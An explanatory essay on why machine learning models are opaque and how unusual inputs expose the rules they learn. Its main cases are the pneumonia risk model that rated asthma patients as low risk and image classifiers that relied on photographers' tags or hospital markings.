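# Opacity in machine learning systems and what unusual cases reveal about it

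## What it means for a learned system to be opaque

Machine learning is a way of making software in which the method comes from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. To make software that tells cats from dogs, for example, developers collect many labelled photographs and run a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose formula until its answers match the labels. The finished formula, called a model, may be very accurate, but it is often opaque, meaning that the people who rely on it see its outputs without understanding how it produces them. Opacity matters mainly because a model can produce correct answers by an unsound method, and may do so for years before it receives an input on which that method fails.

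In a 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell, a researcher at Berkeley's School of Information, separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state knows how its system works but keeps the knowledge to itself. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is the learned system itself, which has many parts and calculates in a way that does not match how people reason. A court can order a lender to disclose its scoring model, and a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but neither helps much with the third source. Because of how training works, even developers with access to every file have the same difficulty understanding the system as everyone else.

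### Training, parameters and activations

A formula might predict the price of a flat as *a* times the floor area, plus *b* times the age of the building, plus *c*. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are its parameters. Training means finding values for them that bring the predictions close to known sale prices. Anyone can then understand the learned rule, since *a* is how much each extra square metre adds to the predicted price.

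A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has the same ingredients in far larger numbers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The first layer multiplies these numbers by parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation such as setting negative sums to zero. It then passes the results to another layer, which does the same. These intermediate results are called activations. They depend on the input, while the parameters, also called weights, stay fixed once training ends.

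Training usually starts from random weights. Each step measures the error *L* of the network's outputs on a batch of examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, a step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇*L*(θ), where ∇*L* lists the slopes of the error and η sets the size of the step. Training a large network takes a great many steps. Its developers choose the data, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, but they do not choose the rule the network learns. OpenAI, in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the result as a web of connections too dense for a person to decipher easily, although its own staff write the rules of training.

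Someone who holds the model file can see everything in it, so opacity of scale and form differs from secrecy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network instead learned a method that uses Fourier transforms to turn each number into waves, which amounts to treating the numbers as angles and adding the angles. Although a child can do the task, researchers worked out the network's method only in retrospect.

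Learned systems are opaque partly because a single weight means nothing apart from the others. The effect of raising it depends on the activations that reach it and on what later layers do with the result. Neurons, the units that each compute one activation, are also hard to interpret because, as Sharkey and colleagues report, one neuron may respond to several kinds of feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. Someone with the full list of weights can compute the output for any chosen input by running the model, but only one input at a time. Sharkey and colleagues argue that understanding the mechanism should do more, letting a person predict the model's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

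### Why good test results leave the rule open

If nobody can read a model's rule from its weights, developers can still test the model. They normally set aside some of their examples at random, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the examples they set aside. A low count is good evidence that the model will do well on future inputs of the same sort, but much weaker evidence of which rule it learned, since many rules can produce the same score.

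D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this situation, which they call underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution, the range and frequency of inputs the model learned from. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other kinds of input, because the procedure has no way to pick the right one.

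The smallest example D'Amour and colleagues give comes from epidemiology. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days *D* for which they stay infectious. With *S* susceptible people in a population of *N*, the number of infected people, *I*, changes at the rate β*IS*/*N* − *I*/*D*. Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the rate reduces to (β − 1/*D*)*I*. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/*D*, however many counts are collected. If the difference is 0.1 per day, β = 1.1 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.15 with *D* = 20 both fit the counts. But the model predicts that the share of the population infected at the peak will be about 0.4% for the short illness and 30% for the long one. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the forecast depends on the value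 of *D* from which the fitting procedure happens to start.

Training leaves far more of a neural network's behavior undetermined. The same researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but any two copies gave different answers to 16% of those photographs on average. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

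Underspecification explains the spread among the 50 copies, but not the fall from 76% to 20% that they all shared. D'Amour and colleagues stress this difference because some faults come from the data and affect every model alike. Some misleading patterns really do predict the label, as one did in the records used to train a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. The best-scoring model has to use such a pattern, and retraining brings it back. Shortcuts are cues that predict the right answer in the available data but have nothing to do with the task. Some are optional, because a model can score about as well without them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to rate how similar two sentences are, and all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. They then measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women or men, and compared this with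 the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

Later work has found the same variation. In medical imaging, according to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), scores shift from one training run to the next, so researchers need more evidence before claiming that one model beats another. Picking the best-scoring seed does not reliably solve the problem, because a seed that does well on one test set may not do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines provable robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the model's answer. The correlation between seeds' results on different test sets was at least 96.6% among models that read handwritten digits, but fell as low as 31.1%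 among models for images of frost on Mars.

A test can miss a wrong rule even when its inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose training has produced a rule whose answers differ from those of the intended rule on 1 input in 1,000. A test of 1,000 independent inputs will include none of those inputs with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the wrong rule will then get the same score as the right one would have. Over a million uses, the two rules would disagree about 1,000 times.

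If two rules disagree on 1 input in 1,000, a test of about 3,000 inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. A single disagreement is easy to overlook, because it changes the score by only a thirtieth of a percentage point and looks like any other error. If the rules disagree on only 1 input in 100,000, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of including no disagreements, yet about ten would still occur in a million uses.

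Language models are an extreme instance because evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas models in public use process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, which is often small but not zero, rather than recording only whether it did. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small sample to the highest that a much larger sample would contain. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful, but somebody has to name the behaviour beforehand (instructions for making chlorine gas, for example), so it cannot forecast a fault that nobody has thought of.

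### Rare, foreign and searched-for inputs

Rules that agree on ordinary inputs diverge on unusual ones, and an input can be unusual in more than one way. Some inputs are merely rare. They belong to the training distribution, but so few of them appear in the training set that a model can get them all wrong with almost no increase in its total error, and they barely affect the weight updates. They are just as scarce in the test set, so an average score hides the model's errors on them. A partial solution, which D'Amour and colleagues include among their "stress tests", is to compute the score separately for each subgroup, but this works only for subgroups that someone has thought to label.

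Other inputs lie outside the training distribution. The training examples do not directly constrain the answer there, so the output depends on how the formula happens to extend beyond them. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only some of the starting weights for the last stage of training. For two of the models, they compared how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two were nearly identical on images from the four types of camera used in training, but differed markedly on images from a fifth type. An eye clinic using the fifth type could not have told from the ordinary test which model to prefer.

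People can also search for failures deliberately, by altering inputs step by step or generating them in large numbers and keeping the ones that make the model fail. It doesn't matter how rarely such inputs occur in ordinary use, because the search can target cases where the model's rule differs from the one its developers intended. D'Amour and colleagues showed this mathematically for a simplified neural network whose first layer of weights is random. They could choose a small fixed shift that, when added to every input, tripled the error of one particular model but barely affected other, equally accurate models. Every model of this type was vulnerable to shifts in some direction, and that direction depended on the random choices made in training. Inputs found this way may never occur by chance, but they are still evidence about the model's rule, and they become a practical danger wherever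 someone has a motive to search for them.

A failure of any of these sorts rules out one idea about the model but leaves many others possible. Because the two retina models diverged on the new camera, they cannot both be detecting the disease by signs that look the same through every lens. The result is still consistent with one of them depending on colour balance, on sharpness, on how the camera crops the edge of the picture, or on some mixture of these. In the two-rules example, a wrong answer eliminates every candidate rule that would have got that input right, but the rules that would have got it wrong remain, and there may be many of them. To choose among the remaining candidates, someone has to propose a specific account of the model's reasons and test it.

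### Explanations and how to check them

Several kinds of method produce such accounts. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form, like the formula for the price of a flat, that a person can read off how each input affects the output. The other methods are applied to opaque models. Attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output and often displays the scores as highlighted words or pixels. As Barez and colleagues note, this indicates which parts matter but not how the model uses them. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* gives the example of a refused borrower who learns that a higher income or credit score would have secured the loan.

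Language models can also produce a written self-report, which may be a justification given alongside the answer or a chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. Finally, researchers can study the model's internal activity by looking for activations that have a recognisable meaning and altering them to see what changes.

Any of these methods can produce a false account. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

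Jacovi and Goldberg reject both people's ratings of an explanation and its helpfulness to them as tests of faithfulness. People who could judge an explanation against the model's real reasons would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Yilun Zhou, an MIT researcher interviewed by MIT News, makes the same point. To show that a helpful explanation can be unfaithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They hold interpretable models to the same standard, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking.

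Researchers can avoid this circularity with an intervention test, in which they draw a prediction from the explanation and check it by changing the model or its input. If certain highlighted words drove the answer, deleting them should lower the model's confidence in that answer (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should preserve it (sufficiency). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a variant for written explanations, in which the researcher inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

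Researchers can also intervene inside the model. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero. In one model, they traced the few connections used to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Those connections still performed the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted those connections. Passing tests like these supports an explanation because the explanation could have failed them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a general requirement, because a check that could not refute an explanation would let almost any explanation pass.

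Intervention tests also have weaknesses. A sentence with half its words deleted is unlike ordinary text, so it may fall outside the training distribution, and the model's answer may change for that reason alone. Sun lists this among the method's limits. Deletion can also hide a word's influence. If a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", removing either word may change nothing, although the model used both. This example violates an assumption on which such tests rely, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it.

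Barez and colleagues note that identical behaviour can come from radically different computations, which contradicts an assumption in the literature that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. For example, one program may add the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time while another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and comparing their answers will not tell them apart. An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs has therefore not yet shown how the model gets them. Sun notes that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so explanations cannot be checked against it, and the tests used instead are proxies that rely on different assumptions.

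Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is a matter of degree. Because an explanation simplifies, there will be inputs on which it does not match the model, so it is more useful to establish how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. An explanation that has passed tests on ordinary inputs may still be wrong about the unusual input that led someone to ask for it.

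## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s a group of researchers and doctors, many of them at the University of Pittsburgh, tried to use machine learning to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Hospital care was expensive, and patients with mild pneumonia could recover more comfortably at home. The group's most accurate model was a neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients because of a pattern that a simpler model had found in the same data (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

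### How accurate the models were

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports one of the project's main experiments. The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record included 46 findings, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network had only about 600 weights, a tiny number by current standards, but Cooper and colleagues noted that it was hard to inspect what the network had learned or to correct it with medical knowledge.

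The usual method in medicine was logistic regression, which multiplies each finding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the project's datasets, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

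That comparison probably overstates the network's advantage. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That study used 2,287 other patients and counted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. Logistic regression scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients but 0.828 after training on only 1,200 of them, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing variables caused the lower score. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. Caruana and colleagues report that the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients.

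### Why the asthma rule was accurate and dangerous

The group also tried a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule that predicts low risk if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. Anyone could read such rules one at a time, and according to one of them, a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

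The researchers took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, as Caruana recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real and suggested an explanation. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospital staff treat them as high-risk patients, admit them at once and often send them straight to intensive care. This works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. The models learned to predict survival from 46 findings about each patient at admission. None of these described the treatment, so the models linked asthma itself to survival.

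This is confounding by treatment, in which the patient's condition influences the treatment and the treatment influences the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if sent home and 5% would die in intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. If hospitals send every asthma patient to intensive care, their records will show a 5% death rate for this group. A model that predicts 5% is correct about past patients. But if doctors rely on that prediction to send asthma patients home, 20% of them will die.

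More generally, for a patient with findings *x*,

P(death | *x*) = Σ_t P(*t* | *x*) × P(death | *x*, *t*),

where *t* runs over the possible treatments. A model trained on past records estimates the left-hand side, which depends on how often hospitals gave each treatment to patients like this one. To decide whether to admit the patient, a doctor needs P(death | *x*, home), the risk if the patient stays at home. The records contained no patients treated at home, so they could not supply this number. Using the model to choose treatments also changes P(*t* | *x*), so the original estimate stops being true.

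An ordinary test cannot detect the problem, because the patients in the test set received the same kind of care as those in the training set. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients whom a model labelled low risk, and one of Ambrosino and colleagues' rule sets achieved this. It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, and the researchers explicitly assumed that patients with a very low death rate there would do no worse at home. This was probably false for asthma patients. The unusual case was an asthma patient treated at home, not asthma itself, and it would have become common only once doctors followed the model.

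Whether the rule is a mistake depends on what it is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want a model to include the asthma pattern, since the insurer needs to know how many patients will survive under the usual treatment.

### Why the group rejected the network

The group had not seen the asthma rule inside the neural network, but inferred that the network had learned the same pattern from the same data. Caruana later said they were "pretty sure" of it. They could have checked by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in some patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell, though this test only works for a pattern that someone already suspects.

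Caruana and colleagues stress that the group could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients. The group was more worried about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The group went ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

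### An additive model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible interpretable model. A generalized additive model adds up a separate contribution from each finding, and their version also includes some pairs of findings:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Here *y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value E[*y*] is the probability of death, *p*. The function g converts *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and β₀ is the baseline. Each f_j is a curve showing how much finding *j* raises or lowers the risk score. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of findings and can be shown as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. The training procedure first fits the curves, then ranks the pairs by how much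 they improve the fit. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

A person can follow the arithmetic for a single patient. A risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to roughly 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to at least 30%.

This model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.854 for the version without pairs, 0.846 for a random forest (an opaque average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small and partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. The logistic regression used measurements such as age grouped into ranges chosen by medical experts, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same ranges.

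The asthma term is a graph with two values, and it shows a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data does not solve the problem. Wheezing and the number of diseases a patient has are also among the 46 findings, so a retrained model could use them as substitutes. If asthma stays in the data, more of its effect remains in a term that an expert can see and correct. The expert still has to choose the new value, because the records do not show how dangerous asthma would be for patients treated at home. The corrected model may score worse on the test set, because asthma patients in that set did survive more often.

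The graphs also showed patterns that were not in the rules. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana's slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) add heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list.

The heart rate graph revealed a different fault. It showed high risk at very low and very high rates, but no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes most healthy adults. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients because the database stored a zero whenever a value was normal or missing. If a nurse entered a true heart rate of 80, the model would be working outside its training distribution, on a part of the curve that no patient's data had shaped.

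The graphs show exactly how the model calculates risk, but not why a pattern exists. Predicted risk jumps at age 67, for example, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' insurance or activity. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or by chance. The graphs also depend on choices made in training. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show noticeably different patterns.

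In the asthma case, people questioned the rule because it conflicted with medical knowledge, which also suggested a likely reason for it. They might have missed a less surprising pattern. If intensive care had only reduced asthma patients' death rate to the average, the asthma graph would have been flat, and probably nobody would have asked about it. Large models are also harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to study, so they displayed only the terms that mattered most for each patient.

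### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that in areas such as medicine and criminal justice, developers should build interpretable models instead of training opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Any other explanation is unfaithful to the model to some degree. For example, a rule based on race might closely imitate a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, because both are correlated with race.

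Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The algorithm that found these rules minimises

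(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Simplicity also reduces clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

However, COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks because its opacity comes from secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The pneumonia network was opaque even to the people who built it.

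Rudin proposes that governments consider banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how well interpretable ones perform. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computation and expert time to build, but thinks the extra effort is worth it to avoid using a flawed model.

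Some medical ethicists reply that patients benefit from reliable predictions whether or not anybody understands them, and that doctors can use their own judgement to catch mistakes. If an opaque model is more accurate, refusing to use it could lead to avoidable deaths. Better predictions can also save money. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues estimated that their network would recommend admitting 42.6% of pneumonia patients, whereas doctors had admitted 59.2%. They calculated that a reduction in admissions of this size across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year, and concluded that even small gains in accuracy were worth pursuing.

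That estimate assumes that 132 test patients who were treated in hospital, out of the 394 for whom the network recommended home treatment, would have done just as well at home. The asthma rule calls that assumption into question. The researchers acknowledged the problem and cited a trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Such a trial is much better evidence than an AUC because it measures what happens when people act on the predictions. But if the researchers had put the neural network into a trial without examining it first, they might have discovered the asthma problem only after sending asthma patients home.

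Defenders of interpretability also reply that a slightly less accurate model can lead to better care if doctors understand it well enough to know when to overrule it. Whether it does depends on how doctors behave, which accuracy scores do not measure.

### Whether interpretable models are as accurate

The dispute matters most where the opaque model is more accurate. Rudin calls it a "myth" that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data that they could correct.

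There is also a theoretical argument that underspecification is an advantage, because the more models fit the data well, the more likely one of them is to be simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that developers who trade accuracy against simplicity during training wrongly assume that the finished models must involve the same trade-off. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), very simple models perform about as well as opaque ones on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. Death from pneumonia is plausibly a noisy outcome, since one patient may die and another with identical findings survive, and no model can predict the difference from those findings.

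Large comparisons are less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. The explainable boosting machine, a modern form of Caruana's additive model, reached 1292 at its best settings, while the leading method, a neural network, reached 1569. On the usual Elo scale, a gap this size means the leader would win about 83% of their contests. TabArena also reports how far each method's error was from the best result on each dataset, because Elo does not measure the size of each win. On average, the best result had 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 6.4% less than the leader. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, a 14.4% reduction would mean an error rate of about 8.6%.

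Opaque methods have since improved. Many of the newest are foundation models for tables, which learn from huge numbers of artificial datasets and then make predictions about a new table without further training. In September 2026, a version of *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked first on the TabArena benchmark. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another such model, which came 11th of 99 methods. Researchers are also trying to make this approach interpretable. For example, GAMformer estimates all the curves of an additive model in a single pass, according to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026).

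The choice of interpretable method matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best at predicting a number, but no method was consistently ahead at choosing between two categories. The study did not include opaque models, so it cannot settle the dispute. It shows, however, that a poor result from one interpretable method is weak evidence about how others would perform.

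*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worst when the outcome depends on many findings in combination. Suppose that three yes-or-no findings are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, and that a patient falls ill only if an odd number of them are present. No single finding or pair of findings predicts the illness, so a model limited to single findings and pairs does no better than chance. A neural network could learn the rule easily. On tabular data, then, opaque models are more accurate on average, but the difference is often small and may disappear on a particular problem. Rudin's weaker proposal would at least make organisations measure the difference.

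These comparisons all use data in tables, and their results do not carry over to images or text. A column for age means something by itself, but the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a photograph shows a cat. Rudin acknowledges that deep neural networks are much more accurate on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. For complex subjects, Rudin suggests models that compare new cases with earlier ones. For text, OpenAI has tried to build in interpretability by setting most of a network's weights to zero, but these networks are small. Developers therefore still rely on opaque models for most work with images and language, and anyone who wants to know the reasons for an answer has to investigate the model after training.

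## Image and speech models that relied on cues unrelated to the task

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose book on the case came out in English in 1911, showed that Hans was responding to cues from people. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that the horse relied on the questioner's subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) states that people gave these cues involuntarily and that his trainer was unaware of them.

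More arithmetic questions would not have revealed how Hans got his answers, because he would have seen the questioner's face each time. Researchers now use his name for models that depend on shortcuts, which pass ordinary tests because the same cues are present in the test data. While the asthma rule came from how hospitals treated their patients, shortcuts in images and recordings more often come from how the data were collected. A model that uses one may therefore fail when its inputs come from another source.

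### A classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics about small patches of the image and takes a weighted sum of them. The researchers scored both by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above pictures without it. On horses, the older classifier scored 80.5 out of 100 and the network scored 81.6.

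The older classifier averaged 60 across all 20 kinds of object and the network averaged 72, so the older classifier's result on horses was surprisingly good. But the two also scored almost the same on sofas, and nobody could have told from the scores alone that anything was wrong with the horse result.

The researchers found the fault with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If unit *i* has activation x_i and a connection of weight w_ij to unit *j*, its contribution is z_ij = x_i w_ij, and its relevance is

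R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

Each unit passes on everything it receives, so the relevance scores of the pixels add up to the output score.

An invented network has two inputs, a patch of the picture showing a tag (value 1) and a patch showing a horse (value 2). Neuron A multiplies the tag value by 3 and the horse value by 0.5, then adds the results to get 3 + 1 = 4. Neuron B does the same with multipliers of 1 and 0.5 and gets 1 + 1 = 2. The score for "horse" is twice A plus B, or 8 + 2 = 10.

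The calculation then runs backwards, starting with a relevance of 8 for A and 2 for B. Three quarters of A's total came from the tag, so the tag gets 6 of the 8 and the horse gets 2. B's relevance splits evenly, 1 to each. The tag ends up with 7 and the horse with 3, so a heatmap of the picture would be brightest at the tag.

In this network, deleting the tag lowers the score from 10 to 3, a fall of exactly 7. Real networks are more complicated. Suppose that neuron A also subtracts 2 from its total and outputs zero if the result is negative. With the tag present, A now outputs 2, the score is 6, and the tag's relevance is 4. Without the tag, A outputs 0 and the score falls to 1, a drop of 5. A pixel's relevance therefore does not measure what would happen if the pixel changed, which can only be found by changing it.

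Negative weights cause another problem, because contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel, leaving a denominator close to zero and producing very large scores. Researchers avoid this with variants of the rule, and the heatmap depends partly on which variant they choose. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants for their two classifiers, and the older one's heatmaps were coarser as a result.

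Even so, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small tag giving their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, and the older classifier labelled it a horse. Both results were consistent with the heatmap.

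The tag cannot explain the whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Many of the untagged photographs were taken at show jumping events, and the classifier relied on hurdles and other surroundings. For boats, it relied on water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled an image of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the group also developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It shrinks the heatmaps, measures how similar they are and sorts them into clusters, which a person then inspects. It found four clusters for the older classifier's horse pictures: horse and rider, hurdles and other surroundings, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones.

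Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips of sky, which the network had learned to use to recognise aeroplanes. They had missed this when they earlier examined heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by eye. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

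### Hospital markings, and why ordinary tests miss them

The same fault occurs in medical images, where it can do more harm than in holiday photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that based its predictions on markings that differed between hospitals. Zech and colleagues reported this kind of failure in 2018. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markings helped to predict the diagnosis even though they showed nothing about a patient's lungs.

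An invented example shows how much such a marking can help a model. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of patients at one and 1% at the other have pneumonia. A model that only recognises the hospital will have an AUC of about 0.78 on the combined images, which might be mistaken for moderate diagnostic skill. Within either hospital, its AUC will be 0.5, no better than guessing.

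Datasets for recognising COVID-19 had a more extreme version of this problem. Liu and colleagues note that the datasets' compilers took X-rays of infected and uninfected people from different sources, so a model could separate the two groups by recognising the source. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) describes an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in the X-rays. Some models performed as well as before, although the rest of the image could hardly have shown signs of COVID-19.

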